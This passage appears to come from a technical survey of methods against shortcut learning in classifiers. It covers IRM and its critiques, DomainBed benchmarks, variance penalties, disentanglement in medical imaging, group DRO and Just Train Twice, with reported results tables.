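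In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) simplify the task enough to work out the penalty's effect by hand. Shape, color and label each take the value +1 or −1. A rule based on color answers c times the color, where c is its confidence, and the loss is half the squared difference between answer and label. The derivative in the penalty is then c² − c·m, where m is the share of pictures on which color and label agree minus the share on which they disagree. In the first training environment m is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and in the second it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The derivative is zero at c = 0.6 in the first and at c = 0.8 in the second, so no value of c above zero makes both derivatives zero. For a rule based on shape, m is calculated from shape and label instead and is 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 makes both derivatives zero.

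The same arithmetic explains why ERM does not penalize the use of color. Among rules that use only color, ERM gives c = 0.7, where the derivatives in the two environments are +0.07 and −0.07. These cancel in the pooled data, but the penalty uses their squares, which add up to 0.0098. The color rule has a total loss of 0.51 over the two environments, compared with 0.75 for the shape rule, so the shape rule does better under the penalty only when λ exceeds about 25.

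The table shows the average accuracy that Arjovsky and colleagues report over ten runs with small neural networks.

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores color | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 lowered training accuracy by nearly 17 percentage points but raised accuracy in the test environment by almost 50. This brought its test accuracy within about six points of that of a network that received no color information.

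However, the comparison favored IRMv1. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily, but tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network with the best minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment. The 66.9% therefore shows that IRMv1 can find the shape rule with suitable settings, but a developer without test data might not find those settings.

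IRM cannot remove a shortcut when the correlation is complete in every environment. If color predicted every label in both training environments, m would be 1 in each, and a color rule with c = 1 would have no penalty. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) may contain an example. It describes another colored version of MNIST, with two colors per label, and two ways of dividing the pictures into environments. One used four environments with a fixed color for each label; the other used two, with the colors of each label mixed 60:40 in one and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM with either division, although training on gray images worked perfectly. If the labels had no colors in common, color determined the label in every environment, and changing the mix of colors would not penalize a color rule.

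### How many environments are enough?

Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, which has one spurious feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) ask how many environments IRM needs when there are more spurious features. In their model, every feature follows a bell curve whose center depends on the label. The centers stay the same across environments for the intended features but change for the d spurious features. They assume unlimited data from each of E environments, so any failure comes from the method rather than from a shortage of examples.

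When the representation and classifier are linear (weighted sums), IRM finds the best rule based only on intended features if there are more environments than spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. If there are no more environments than spurious features, and the environments' centers are linearly independent, IRM's best solution uses spurious features. This happens because some weighted sum of the spurious features passes IRM's test for invariance. Each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy for the same classifier to be best everywhere, and the equations have a solution when there are at least as many weights as equations. The weighted sum also carries extra information about the label, so using it lowers the training loss. In some cases, a rule that uses only spurious features makes fewer training errors than the best rule based on the intended ones.

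By this count, a developer facing 100 spurious features would need 101 environments. The tumor image collection Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, which in this model would be enough for only two spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues had also proved that enough environments guarantee success in a linear setting, but their theorem required even more environments and gave no lower limit on the number needed. They noted that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

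Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM can fail more badly with nonlinear predictors, such as neural networks. They construct a predictor that uses only the intended features when the spurious features have values typical of some training environment, and otherwise uses all the features, as an ERM classifier would. On the training data, this predictor almost always gives the same answers as the intended rule, and its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. In an environment sufficiently unlike the training ones, the spurious features of nearly every picture fall outside the typical ranges, so the predictor behaves like an ERM classifier. If the spurious correlations are reversed strongly enough there, it gets almost every picture wrong.

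This proof shows that such a predictor exists and that its IRM penalty is very small, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs training environments that hardly overlap, so that the predictor can recognize which environment a picture came from. Colored MNIST doesn't meet this condition, because both training environments contain red and green versions of every digit, in different proportions. Images from different hospitals may well meet it, because the pneumonia classifier described earlier could tell the hospitals apart.

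More encouragingly, Kamath and colleagues show that almost any two different environments are enough to identify every invariant rule, provided there are finitely many possible inputs and the environments vary regularly enough (their probabilities are analytic functions of some underlying quantity). This result applies to the original two-level version of IRM, which places no restriction on the classifier w. For the scalar w in IRMv1, their guarantee requires infinitely many environments.

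Even if IRM finds every invariant rule, it may choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features that are each invariant on their own but not together. A rule based on the first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. A rule based on the second has a loss that varies, and it can be below 0.47 in every training environment but above 0.47 in others. In that case, IRM picks the second rule because its training loss is lower, even though it does worse than the first in some new environments.

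### When the penalty misses the shortcut

IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying every score by the same number would reduce the loss. The original IRM also considers classifiers that change some scores and not others. Kamath and colleagues show that this difference matters even in their simplified Colored MNIST.

In their example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Color agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test, so shape now matches the label more often than color in both training and test. The table gives the squared loss of each method's ideal solution. For IRMv1, this is the solution with the penalty fully enforced.

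| | Training, color 80% | Training, color 75% | Test, color 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always answer 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 does worse at test time than ERM because it relies more on color. When shape and color both point to +1, it outputs 0.96, slightly above the average labels for those pictures in the two training environments (about 0.95 and 0.93). When shape points to +1 and color to −1, it outputs 0.29, below the average labels of about 0.38 and 0.50. Raising all the outputs together would help on the pictures where shape and color disagree and hurt equally where they agree. The derivative is therefore zero in both environments, so IRMv1 allows a rule that is not invariant.

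Collecting more environments doesn't necessarily help. IRMv1 would learn the same rule however many environments were added, as long as color agreed with the label more than 72% of the time in each. Increasing λ makes the solution worse, moving it steadily from ERM's rule toward the one that relies more on color.

The damage in this example is limited to confidence. Every rule in the table except "always answer 0" still gives the answer that shape indicates, so each would classify 90% of the test pictures correctly. The higher loss matters to anyone who uses the scores as probabilities.

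To see whether real networks behave the same way, Kamath and colleagues trained networks 100 times with each method, using random settings. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the run that best satisfied IRMv1's training objective did notably worse on the test than always answering 0. On the altered version, the two methods had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer with a network that processed the gray image and the color separately, which is closer to the simplified model.

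Limited data also cause a problem, because a 25% rate of flipped labels might come out as 24.5% in one sample and 25.5% in another, and then even the shape rule is not exactly invariant. When Kamath and colleagues fully enforced the penalty on three environments with small discrepancies like these, the only rule left was to answer 0 every time. So λ has to be large enough to exclude color but small enough to keep shape, and they knew of no principled way to choose it.

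*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports what looks like this kind of collapse in practice. With one of the paper's two training procedures, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 on both training and test data in two versions of Colored MNIST. A classifier gets the same loss by assigning a probability of 50% to every picture. The other procedure lowered the test loss to 0.47 on one version but left it at 0.69 on the other. The paper's own alternative to IRM reached 0.29 and 0.64, fairly close to the 0.24 and 0.58 of its oracle reference model.

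### DomainBed

The theoretical objections don't show how IRM compares with ERM on ordinary image collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original IRM paper, built the test suite DomainBed to answer such questions (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020).

The first version of DomainBed has seven datasets and nine methods, including ERM and IRM. Besides Colored MNIST, the datasets include digits rotated by different angles, pictures of the same objects in different styles, and wild animals photographed at different locations. Each experiment hides one environment for testing and trains on the others. Every method gets 20 random choices of settings per test environment, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. They compared three ways to choose among the 20 networks:

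- accuracy on held-out pictures from the training environments;
- accuracy on a training environment left out for this purpose, averaged over each environment in turn;
- accuracy on pictures from the test environment, which a real developer would not have.

| How the network was chosen | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
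| Left-out training environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The Colored MNIST figures average over three choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% in the original paper. IRM beats ERM by almost 12 points when models are selected using test pictures, but this advantage disappears when they are selected using validation pictures from the training environments, because color predicts the labels of those pictures too.

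In the last row, IRM's small lead in the average over all the datasets comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM about 69.0%, even though both had the benefit of test pictures. None of the other methods beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule for choosing the network. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose by accuracy in the training environments, the best method was CORAL, which makes the features from different environments statistically similar. It averaged 67.2%, compared with 67.0% for ERM.

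ERM also beat the best previously published results on four standard datasets. On PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, up from 84.5% for the previous best method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training pictures, such as cropping and altering the colors. They note that other methods might also improve with these techniques, so their result does not refute the earlier work.

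Most of DomainBed doesn't test what IRM was designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that the environment changes the relation between picture and label only in Colored MNIST, while in the other datasets it mainly changes what the pictures look like. A network may fail on a cartoon dog because it has never seen a cartoon, rather than because it relied on a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ERM to do well when people label pictures by looking at them, since the picture then nearly determines the label in every environment. DomainBed is therefore strong evidence that IRM rarely helps on common image collections, but weaker evidence about collections in which a spurious correlation varies. The same caution applies to IRM's poor result on Camelyon17.

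### Variance penalties

One response was to change the penalty. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose V-REx, which adds the variance of the losses across environments:

minimize: Σ_e R_e + λ · Var(R_1, …, R_m)

Here m is the number of training environments. In the simplified Colored MNIST, the color rule with c = 0.7 has a loss of about 0.33 where color agrees with the label 80% of the time and 0.19 where it agrees 90% of the time. The shape rule has a loss of 0.375 in both environments. A large λ makes the shape rule preferable even though its loss is higher in both. The method is called "risk extrapolation" because a loss that barely changes between the training environments should also change little when environments differ more in the same way, as they do when color reverses at test.

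V-REx can increase the loss in the easiest environment to bring it closer to the losses in the others. Group DRO's objective doesn't reward this, because it focuses on whichever group or environment has the highest loss. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx significantly outperformed IRM on modified versions of Colored MNIST and on simulated robotics tasks where the mix of inputs changed along with the spurious correlation.

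V-REx can reduce accuracy when some environments are harder for legitimate reasons. If one hospital's scans are blurrier, even a doctor would make more mistakes there. V-REx penalizes the resulting difference in loss too, and can reduce it by making the classifier worse at the other hospitals. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that IRM works better in such cases, because it allows the loss to differ as long as the same classifier is best everywhere. Like IRM, V-REx needs many environments, since Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to variance penalties.

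### Inferring the environments

Many datasets don't record where each example was collected. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) proposes EIIL, a method that creates the environments itself. It takes a trained classifier, usually one trained by ERM, and searches for the division of the training data on which that classifier most violates invariance. It then trains a new network on these environments with a method such as IRM.

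For a classifier that follows color, the penalty is largest when one environment contains the pictures whose color agrees with the label and the other contains the rest. Color then predicts the label perfectly in one environment and is always wrong in the other, a much larger difference than between 80% and 90%. But if the first classifier had followed shape, the same search would divide the pictures by whether shape agrees with the label, and IRM would remove the intended concept. The method therefore depends on the first classifier having learned the shortcut. It also needs some examples that break the correlation, because otherwise the second environment would be empty.

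*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) replaces the two separate stages with alternating updates. One network infers the environments, and a second, the only one needed after training, learns an invariant rule from them. The first network then uses what the second has learned to improve the division. These repeated updates may correct a poor initial division, but the method still has to infer from the data alone which features people would consider spurious.

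### Evidence from 2026

Recent work again finds that IRM depends on differences between the environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses artificial data in which the strength of the spurious correlation varies by a controlled amount. As the environments became more diverse, both ERM and IRM improved, and IRM gained more in worst-group accuracy. The gains were clearest with small to moderate amounts of data, and the paper concludes that such methods are most fragile when examples and diversity are both limited. The data are artificial and fit IRM's assumptions, so the experiment is better evidence of when IRM can help than of how often it will.

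*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, also builds its training environments by varying the strength of the spurious correlations. This is a sensible way to test IRM, but a developer who could do this in practice would already know the spurious features and could try more direct remedies.

Delzer and Bender describe IRM as one of several research traditions that pursue the same goal but mostly cite their own work. They left it out of their 2026 comparison of correction methods, so their results don't show whether it would have helped. They cite several large comparisons, including DomainBed, as evidence that ERM sometimes matches or beats the newer methods.

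## Can the concept and the shortcut be separated inside the network?

Invariant risk minimization is meant to remove a spurious feature without developers having to know what it is. If they do know, they can try disentanglement, which means storing different properties of an input, such as the spurious feature and the intended concept, in separate parts of the network's internal representation. For example, if the network stored information about a bird in one set of numbers and the background in another, a classifier that received only the first set couldn't use the background.

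### Why pictures alone are not enough

Researchers often think of pictures as the product of a few underlying factors, such as the kind of bird, its size and the background. Disentanglement has no generally accepted formal definition, but *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual idea, which is that a change in one factor should change only one number, or group of numbers, in the representation. The leading methods tried to achieve this with unlabeled pictures. They used variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress each picture into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, and added penalties that push those numbers toward statistical independence.

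Independence is not enough, however. Suppose that the thickness a and the slant b of handwritten strokes vary independently, that both follow the same bell curve around zero, and that the pictures depend on nothing else. Now define two other quantities:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and anyone who knows them can work out a and b. A process that made pictures from u and v would produce the same pictures in the same proportions, so we can't tell from the pictures which pair people have in mind. A network that stores a and b separately is perfectly disentangled if the "real" factors are thickness and slant, but completely entangled if they are u and v, because changing u alone changes both a and b.

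Locatello and colleagues prove that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations keep the joint distribution of the factors the same but make every new factor depend on every old one.

The theorem applies to methods that receive only pictures and must work for any process that might have produced them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that unlimited data would not help such methods. But the theorem does not account for structure that real pictures may have, which could help a suitable network find the factors people care about. So it proves that disentanglement needs either labels or built-in assumptions that match the data, but does not show how well disentanglement works with them. The theorem formally covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues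 expect a similar result for dependent ones.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not identify the well-disentangled models without labels. They found no evidence that better disentanglement let a later classifier learn from fewer examples.

Shortcuts make separation harder because these methods push the stored factors toward independence, while a spurious feature is by definition correlated with the concept. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) tested 4,260 models on data with correlated factors and found that existing methods failed to separate those factors. A correction after training could realign the representation using very few labels.

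### A concept part and a shortcut part

The supervised methods use two labels for each training picture, one for the intended concept and one for the spurious feature. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compare several of them within a common design. An encoder turns each picture into a representation with a concept part z₁ and a shortcut part z₂. One weighted sum predicts the main label y₁, such as a disease, from z₁ alone. Another predicts the spurious label y₂, such as the patient's sex, from z₂ alone. Training minimizes

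½ · [ L₁(z₁, y₁) + L₂(z₂, y₂) ] + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

- L₁ and L₂ are the classification losses, which make each part useful for its own label.
- D measures the statistical dependence between the two parts.
- λ sets how much separation counts relative to accuracy.

With λ = 0, this is ERM on two tasks. Both z₁ and z₂ can then encode the patient's sex, and z₁ will tend to if sex helps predict the disease in the training data.

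The methods differ mainly in how they calculate D. **Distance correlation** measures how far apart each pair of pictures in a batch is in z₁ and in z₂. The score is high if pairs that are far apart in one part also tend to be far apart in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1, and in theory is 0 only when the two parts are independent.

**Mutual information** measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. It is hard to calculate directly, so researchers train a second network to estimate it. This network receives pairs of z₁ and z₂, some from the same picture and some from different pictures, and learns to score the two kinds differently. If it can't distinguish them, the estimate is zero. The estimate is a lower bound, so a poor second network can also make it low. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) notes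 that reducing a lower bound does not guarantee a reduction in the mutual information itself.

**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares the overall distribution of values in z₁ with that in z₂. Müller and Berens include it to encourage independence, but the formula they give doesn't measure it. If z₁ and z₂ were identical for every picture, they would be as dependent as possible, yet their distributions would match and the penalty would be about zero.

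Adversarial training tries to remove the shortcut from the whole representation instead of confining it to a separate part. One classifier predicts the disease from the representation, and a second classifier, the adversary, predicts the patient's sex from it. Training adjusts the adversary to predict sex as well as possible, while adjusting the encoder to make those predictions worse. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) does both at once with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the encoder's output to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the corrections sent back to the encoder by −λ, so the encoder's weights change in a way that hurts the adversary instead of helping it. Both that paper and the later *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) used the layer to remove information about which of two collections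 a picture came from.

### Results with a 95% correlation

Müller and Berens tested these methods on three datasets:

- handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the spurious feature is thin or thick writing;
- chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, where the task is to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the spurious feature is the patient's sex;
- retinal scans, where the task is to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) and the spurious feature is an artificial filter that removes some of the image's fine detail.

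They selected the training pictures so that the two labels matched in 95% of cases and each label was split about evenly. There were three test sets: the original, a balanced one with no correlation between the labels, and a reversed one in which 95% of the pictures had combinations that were rare in training.

They also tried rebalancing, alone and combined with the other methods. Rebalancing repeats pictures from the rare combinations during training to weaken the correlation. The score is AUROC, another name for the AUC used with Spurious ImageNet, given as a percentage, so 50 is chance. The table shows averages on the reversed test sets over five training runs.

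| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 97 |
| Adversarial training | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Adversarial training + rebalancing | 96 | 72 | 92 |
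| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 | 77 | 93 |

The chest X-rays show the largest differences. ERM did slightly worse than chance on the reversed set, though it scored 79 on both the original and balanced sets. Distance correlation alone barely helped. Rebalancing alone reached 84, and no more elaborate method clearly beat it, because the top scores have standard deviations of 3 to 5 points. Rebalancing also raised the score on the original test set from 79 to 88.

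The retinal scan results are the strongest evidence for disentanglement. Distance correlation with rebalancing scored 98 and varied very little between runs, while rebalancing alone averaged 90 with a standard deviation of 9. The distance correlation penalty seems to have made training more reliable and the classifier more accurate on this dataset.

The benefit also depends on how strong the correlation is. For the digits, Müller and Berens found no substantial improvement over ERM when the correlation was 85% or lower. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points, and on the retinal scans they gained as much as 40 to 50. The X-ray classifiers already benefited at 70% to 85%.

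Estimating mutual information is slow because of the second network. On the digits, training this way took 501 minutes, compared with 1 minute for ERM and 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing. The gap was smaller on the X-rays, where training took 52, 6 and 3 minutes respectively.

### What the concept part still contains

A good score on the reversed set doesn't prove that the network stored the two features separately. Müller and Berens checked whether it did with a nearest-neighbor test. For each picture in the balanced test set, they found the 30 closest pictures in z₁ and used their spurious labels to guess its own. If z₁ contained no information about the spurious feature, these guesses would be right about 50% of the time. The table shows how often they were right for the main methods.

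| Method | Writing style | Patient's sex | Image filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Mutual information | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| Adversarial training | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 98% | 60% | 96% |

With rebalancing alone, the digit classifier scored 97 on the reversed set, within a point of the best methods, but the writing style was even easier to recover from z₁ than under ERM. Rebalancing removes most of the benefit of using the spurious feature but does little to remove that feature from the representation. A classifier can be accurate without separating the concept from the shortcut, because its last layer can give no weight to the spurious information that the representation still contains.

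MMD with rebalancing made the writing style and the image filter almost perfectly recoverable from the concept part. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. The simpler explanation is that its penalty does not require independence, so two parts that contain the same information can satisfy it.

It is less clear how much harm leftover information does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models. They froze each model's representation and trained a new last layer to predict the patient's age, race or sex from it. They caution that a model may contain this information without using it, but models that allowed more accurate predictions of a demographic attribute also tended to have larger differences in error rates between demographic groups. The correlation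 was 0.82 for age when the task was recognizing healthy X-rays. On data from other hospitals, the models with less demographic information in their representations were often the fairest.

A correlation across models can't show that the stored information causes the errors. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a more direct check. It adds an output that predicts the sensitive attribute and varies that output's effect on training, which makes the network store more or less information about the attribute. If the network relies on the attribute, its fairness should change systematically with the amount stored. The check can detect a shortcut but does not measure how much harm the shortcut does.

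The nearest-neighbor results may also be hard to reproduce in larger networks. Müller and Berens used a representation of only four numbers, two for each part, which leaves little room for unwanted information. With distance correlation and rebalancing, the concept part shrank further, until the pictures lay almost along a single line. Müller and Berens leave larger representations, which could capture more complex features, to future work.

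### Losing useful information

Making the two parts of the representation completely independent conflicts with accuracy if the labels are correlated. Funke and colleagues prove that if two properties share information in the training data, and the two parts share none, at least one part must lack some information about its own property. The loss can be large. When two evenly split labels agree 95% of the time, as in the experiments of Müller and Berens, each label provides about 0.71 of the one bit needed to know the other. If z₁ perfectly identified the disease and z₂ the patient's sex, the two parts would have to share at least about 0.71 bits.

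Funke and colleagues propose a weaker requirement called conditional independence. z₁ should carry no information about z₂ among patients with the disease, among patients without it, among women, or among men. This allows only the dependence that comes from the labels. They compare the two requirements on a small problem with an exact solution, in which a weighted sum has to recover two properties from noisy measurements. The table shows how much of the variation in the properties each solution explains.

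| | Correlation of 0.8, as in training | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Full independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Full independence is worse than no penalty in both columns. Conditional independence lowers accuracy by one percentage point on data like the training data, and accuracy falls no further when the correlation disappears. Funke and colleagues also applied it to photos from CelebA in which most men smiled and most women didn't. A network with no penalty failed on 49% of the rare photos of unsmiling men, and conditional independence reduced this to 25%.

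This conflict probably explains part of the benefit of combining distance correlation with rebalancing. If both combinations of labels are equally common in the training data, the labels no longer share information, and the two parts can be independent without losing any information. On the chest X-rays, adding rebalancing raised distance correlation's score from 49 to 85. The conflict can't be the full explanation, though, because the mutual information penalty scored 85 without rebalancing.

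Separating the concept from the shortcut can lower performance on data that resembles the training set. An earlier comparison, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), also tested classifiers on held-out X-rays with the same 95% correlation as the training data. ERM scored 98.5 on these and 45.8 on the reversed set, while the mutual information penalty scored 93.8 and 87.7. At a hospital whose patients matched the training data, the classifier trained with the penalty would therefore be about five points less accurate, and the change it protects against might never happen. Some loss is unavoidable, since part of the 98.5 came from the shortcut.

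Removal can also damage the concept directly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) studies text classifiers, using the example of predicting a person's profession without using gender. Many removal methods train a classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the representation, then remove whatever information the probe uses. Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe may use profession too, even if the gender features alone predict gender perfectly. Standard training favors the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. If profession happens to separate the men and women closest to the boundary, the probe can widen the gap by using profession as well as gender.

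One common method then deletes the direction the probe found. This removes some information about profession and mixes the rest with gender. Repeating the step many times, as its users recommend, can delete everything and leave a classifier that guesses at random. When Kumar and colleagues started from a classifier that did not use the unwanted feature, the method either made it start using the feature or reduced its accuracy.

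Adversarial training has a similar weakness. Several representations may reduce the adversary to chance accuracy, and the one that gives the main classifier the largest margin may still contain gender. On most of the four datasets that Kumar and colleagues tested, adversarial training left about as much of the unwanted feature as ordinary training did. Their proofs assume a fixed encoder followed by linear layers, so they don't directly apply to the X-ray networks, but the nearest-neighbor test on those networks still recovered the patient's sex 69% of the time.

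### Shortcuts that nobody has labeled

All these supervised methods require developers to name the spurious feature in advance and label it in the training pictures. That is realistic for a patient's sex or the hospital that took a scan, which medical records usually contain, but much harder for a stray marker on the film. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another shortcut after training removes the one developers knew about.

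*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this warning. The networks were trained to tell younger from older people's brain scans, using data in which age group was correlated with both sex and the study that supplied the scan. Without a mutual information penalty, accuracy fell from 96.3% on data with the training correlations to 27.2% on data with both reversed. With a penalty for only one of the two features, accuracy on the reversed data reached just 45.7%, which is below chance. A penalty for both features raised it to 82.8%.

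Simple rebalancing did nearly as well (81.9%) and did better on a balanced test set (87.3% compared with 82.6%). On chest X-rays with two shortcuts, rebalancing scored 70.3% on the reversed data and the penalty scored 70.4%. Rebalancing also left the spurious features almost unrecoverable from the concept part in these experiments, but not in most of Müller and Berens's results, so how well it separates features seems to depend on the data and the network. Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing slows training, because it more than tripled the size of their brain-scan training set.

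The impossibility theorem implies that a method without shortcut labels must assume something about what a shortcut looks like. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, assume that the numbers in a disentangled representation that correlate most strongly with the label are the shortcuts. They train a VAE together with a classifier and add random noise to each number in proportion to its correlation with the label. The classifier has to give the right answer despite the noise, and nearly the same answer with and without it. This leaves the shortcut in the representation but makes the classifier less sensitive to it.

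The assumption suits Colored MNIST, where color predicts the label better than shape does. It would backfire if a single number stored the intended concept and predicted the label better than any spurious feature, because that number would receive the most noise. The method also depends on how well the VAE separates the features. When Pal and colleagues trained it on Waterbirds without any of the birds on unusual backgrounds, its accuracy on the worst group was only 31.0%, compared with 23.9% for ERM and 11.2% for an earlier method that splits the representation and discards the shortcut part. With features from a pretrained network and the usual training set, which includes some of those birds, its worst-group accuracy was 87.3%, well above ERM's 72.6%. But Just Train Twice, which also needs no shortcut labels in training and doesn't try to separate the features, reached 86.7%.

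## How much do group labels and reweighting help?

Developers can change how much each training example counts instead of changing what a network stores. In the Waterbirds dataset, water birds on land are so rare that a network can get all of them wrong in training and still have a low average loss. Reweighting makes those mistakes add more to the loss. The main methods differ in how they find the examples that need more weight and in whether they retrain the whole network or only its last layer.

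### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss of ERM with the average loss of the worst group:

minimize over θ: max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and n_g for the number of training examples in group g. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished classifier takes only the image as input.

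An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group currently had the highest loss, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version shifts the emphasis gradually. It gives each group a weight q_g, with all the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's q_g by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size.
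3. Rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to lower the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

With η = 0.1, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by 1.22, while a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.01. After ten draws from each group at these losses, the harder group's weight has grown almost seven times as much as the other group's. As the harder group's loss falls, the emphasis shifts to other groups. Training takes less than 5% longer than with ERM.

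Group DRO may not help at all if the network can memorize the small groups. With standard settings, the network memorized the training photos just as it did with ERM, so the loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had almost nothing left to reduce. On new CelebA photos, its worst-group accuracy was no higher than ERM's. On Waterbirds, it reached 76.9%, better than ERM but far below what group DRO could reach with other settings. Other forms of reweighting have the same problem, because a loss of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

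Sagawa and colleagues solved this by preventing memorization, either by stopping training early or by penalizing large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual. The network then can't fit every photo, and the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training photos correctly, while group DRO classified 97.5%. On new photos, the figures were 21.3% and 84.6%.

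With group DRO, small groups still lost more accuracy on new photos than large groups did. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell 15.4 points from training photos to new photos for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a tuned constant and n_g is the number of training photos in the group. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 water birds on land than for the 3,498 land birds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

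A simpler alternative is to draw equally often from every group throughout training. In a wider search over settings, this reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On a text task where the network had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%. It seems to have overemphasized the rarest group in that task. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that, for losses shaped like those of neural networks, there may be no fixed weights that lead to group DRO's solution.

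### Just Train Twice

Labeling the group of every training example is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) needs group labels only for the validation data. It trains a network by ERM for a limited time, collects the training examples that network misclassifies, and then trains a new network on data that repeats each of those examples many times. This assumes that the first network learns the shortcut and so mostly misclassifies examples where the shortcut fails.

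The proxy is rough. The approximate shares below are based on Liu and colleagues' figures for how much more often each Waterbirds group appears among the first network's errors than in the training data.

| Group | Share of training photos | Share of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 73% | 1–2% |
| Water birds on water | 22% | 53% |
| Land birds on water | 4% | 27% |
| Water birds on land | 1% | 19% |

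More than half of the errors are water birds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network gets these wrong because water birds of any kind are fairly rare in the training data. Giving them extra weight helps, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. The method therefore works partly by balancing the two classes. The choice of photos within each group hardly matters, since replacing each error with a random photo from the same group gave 86.0%.

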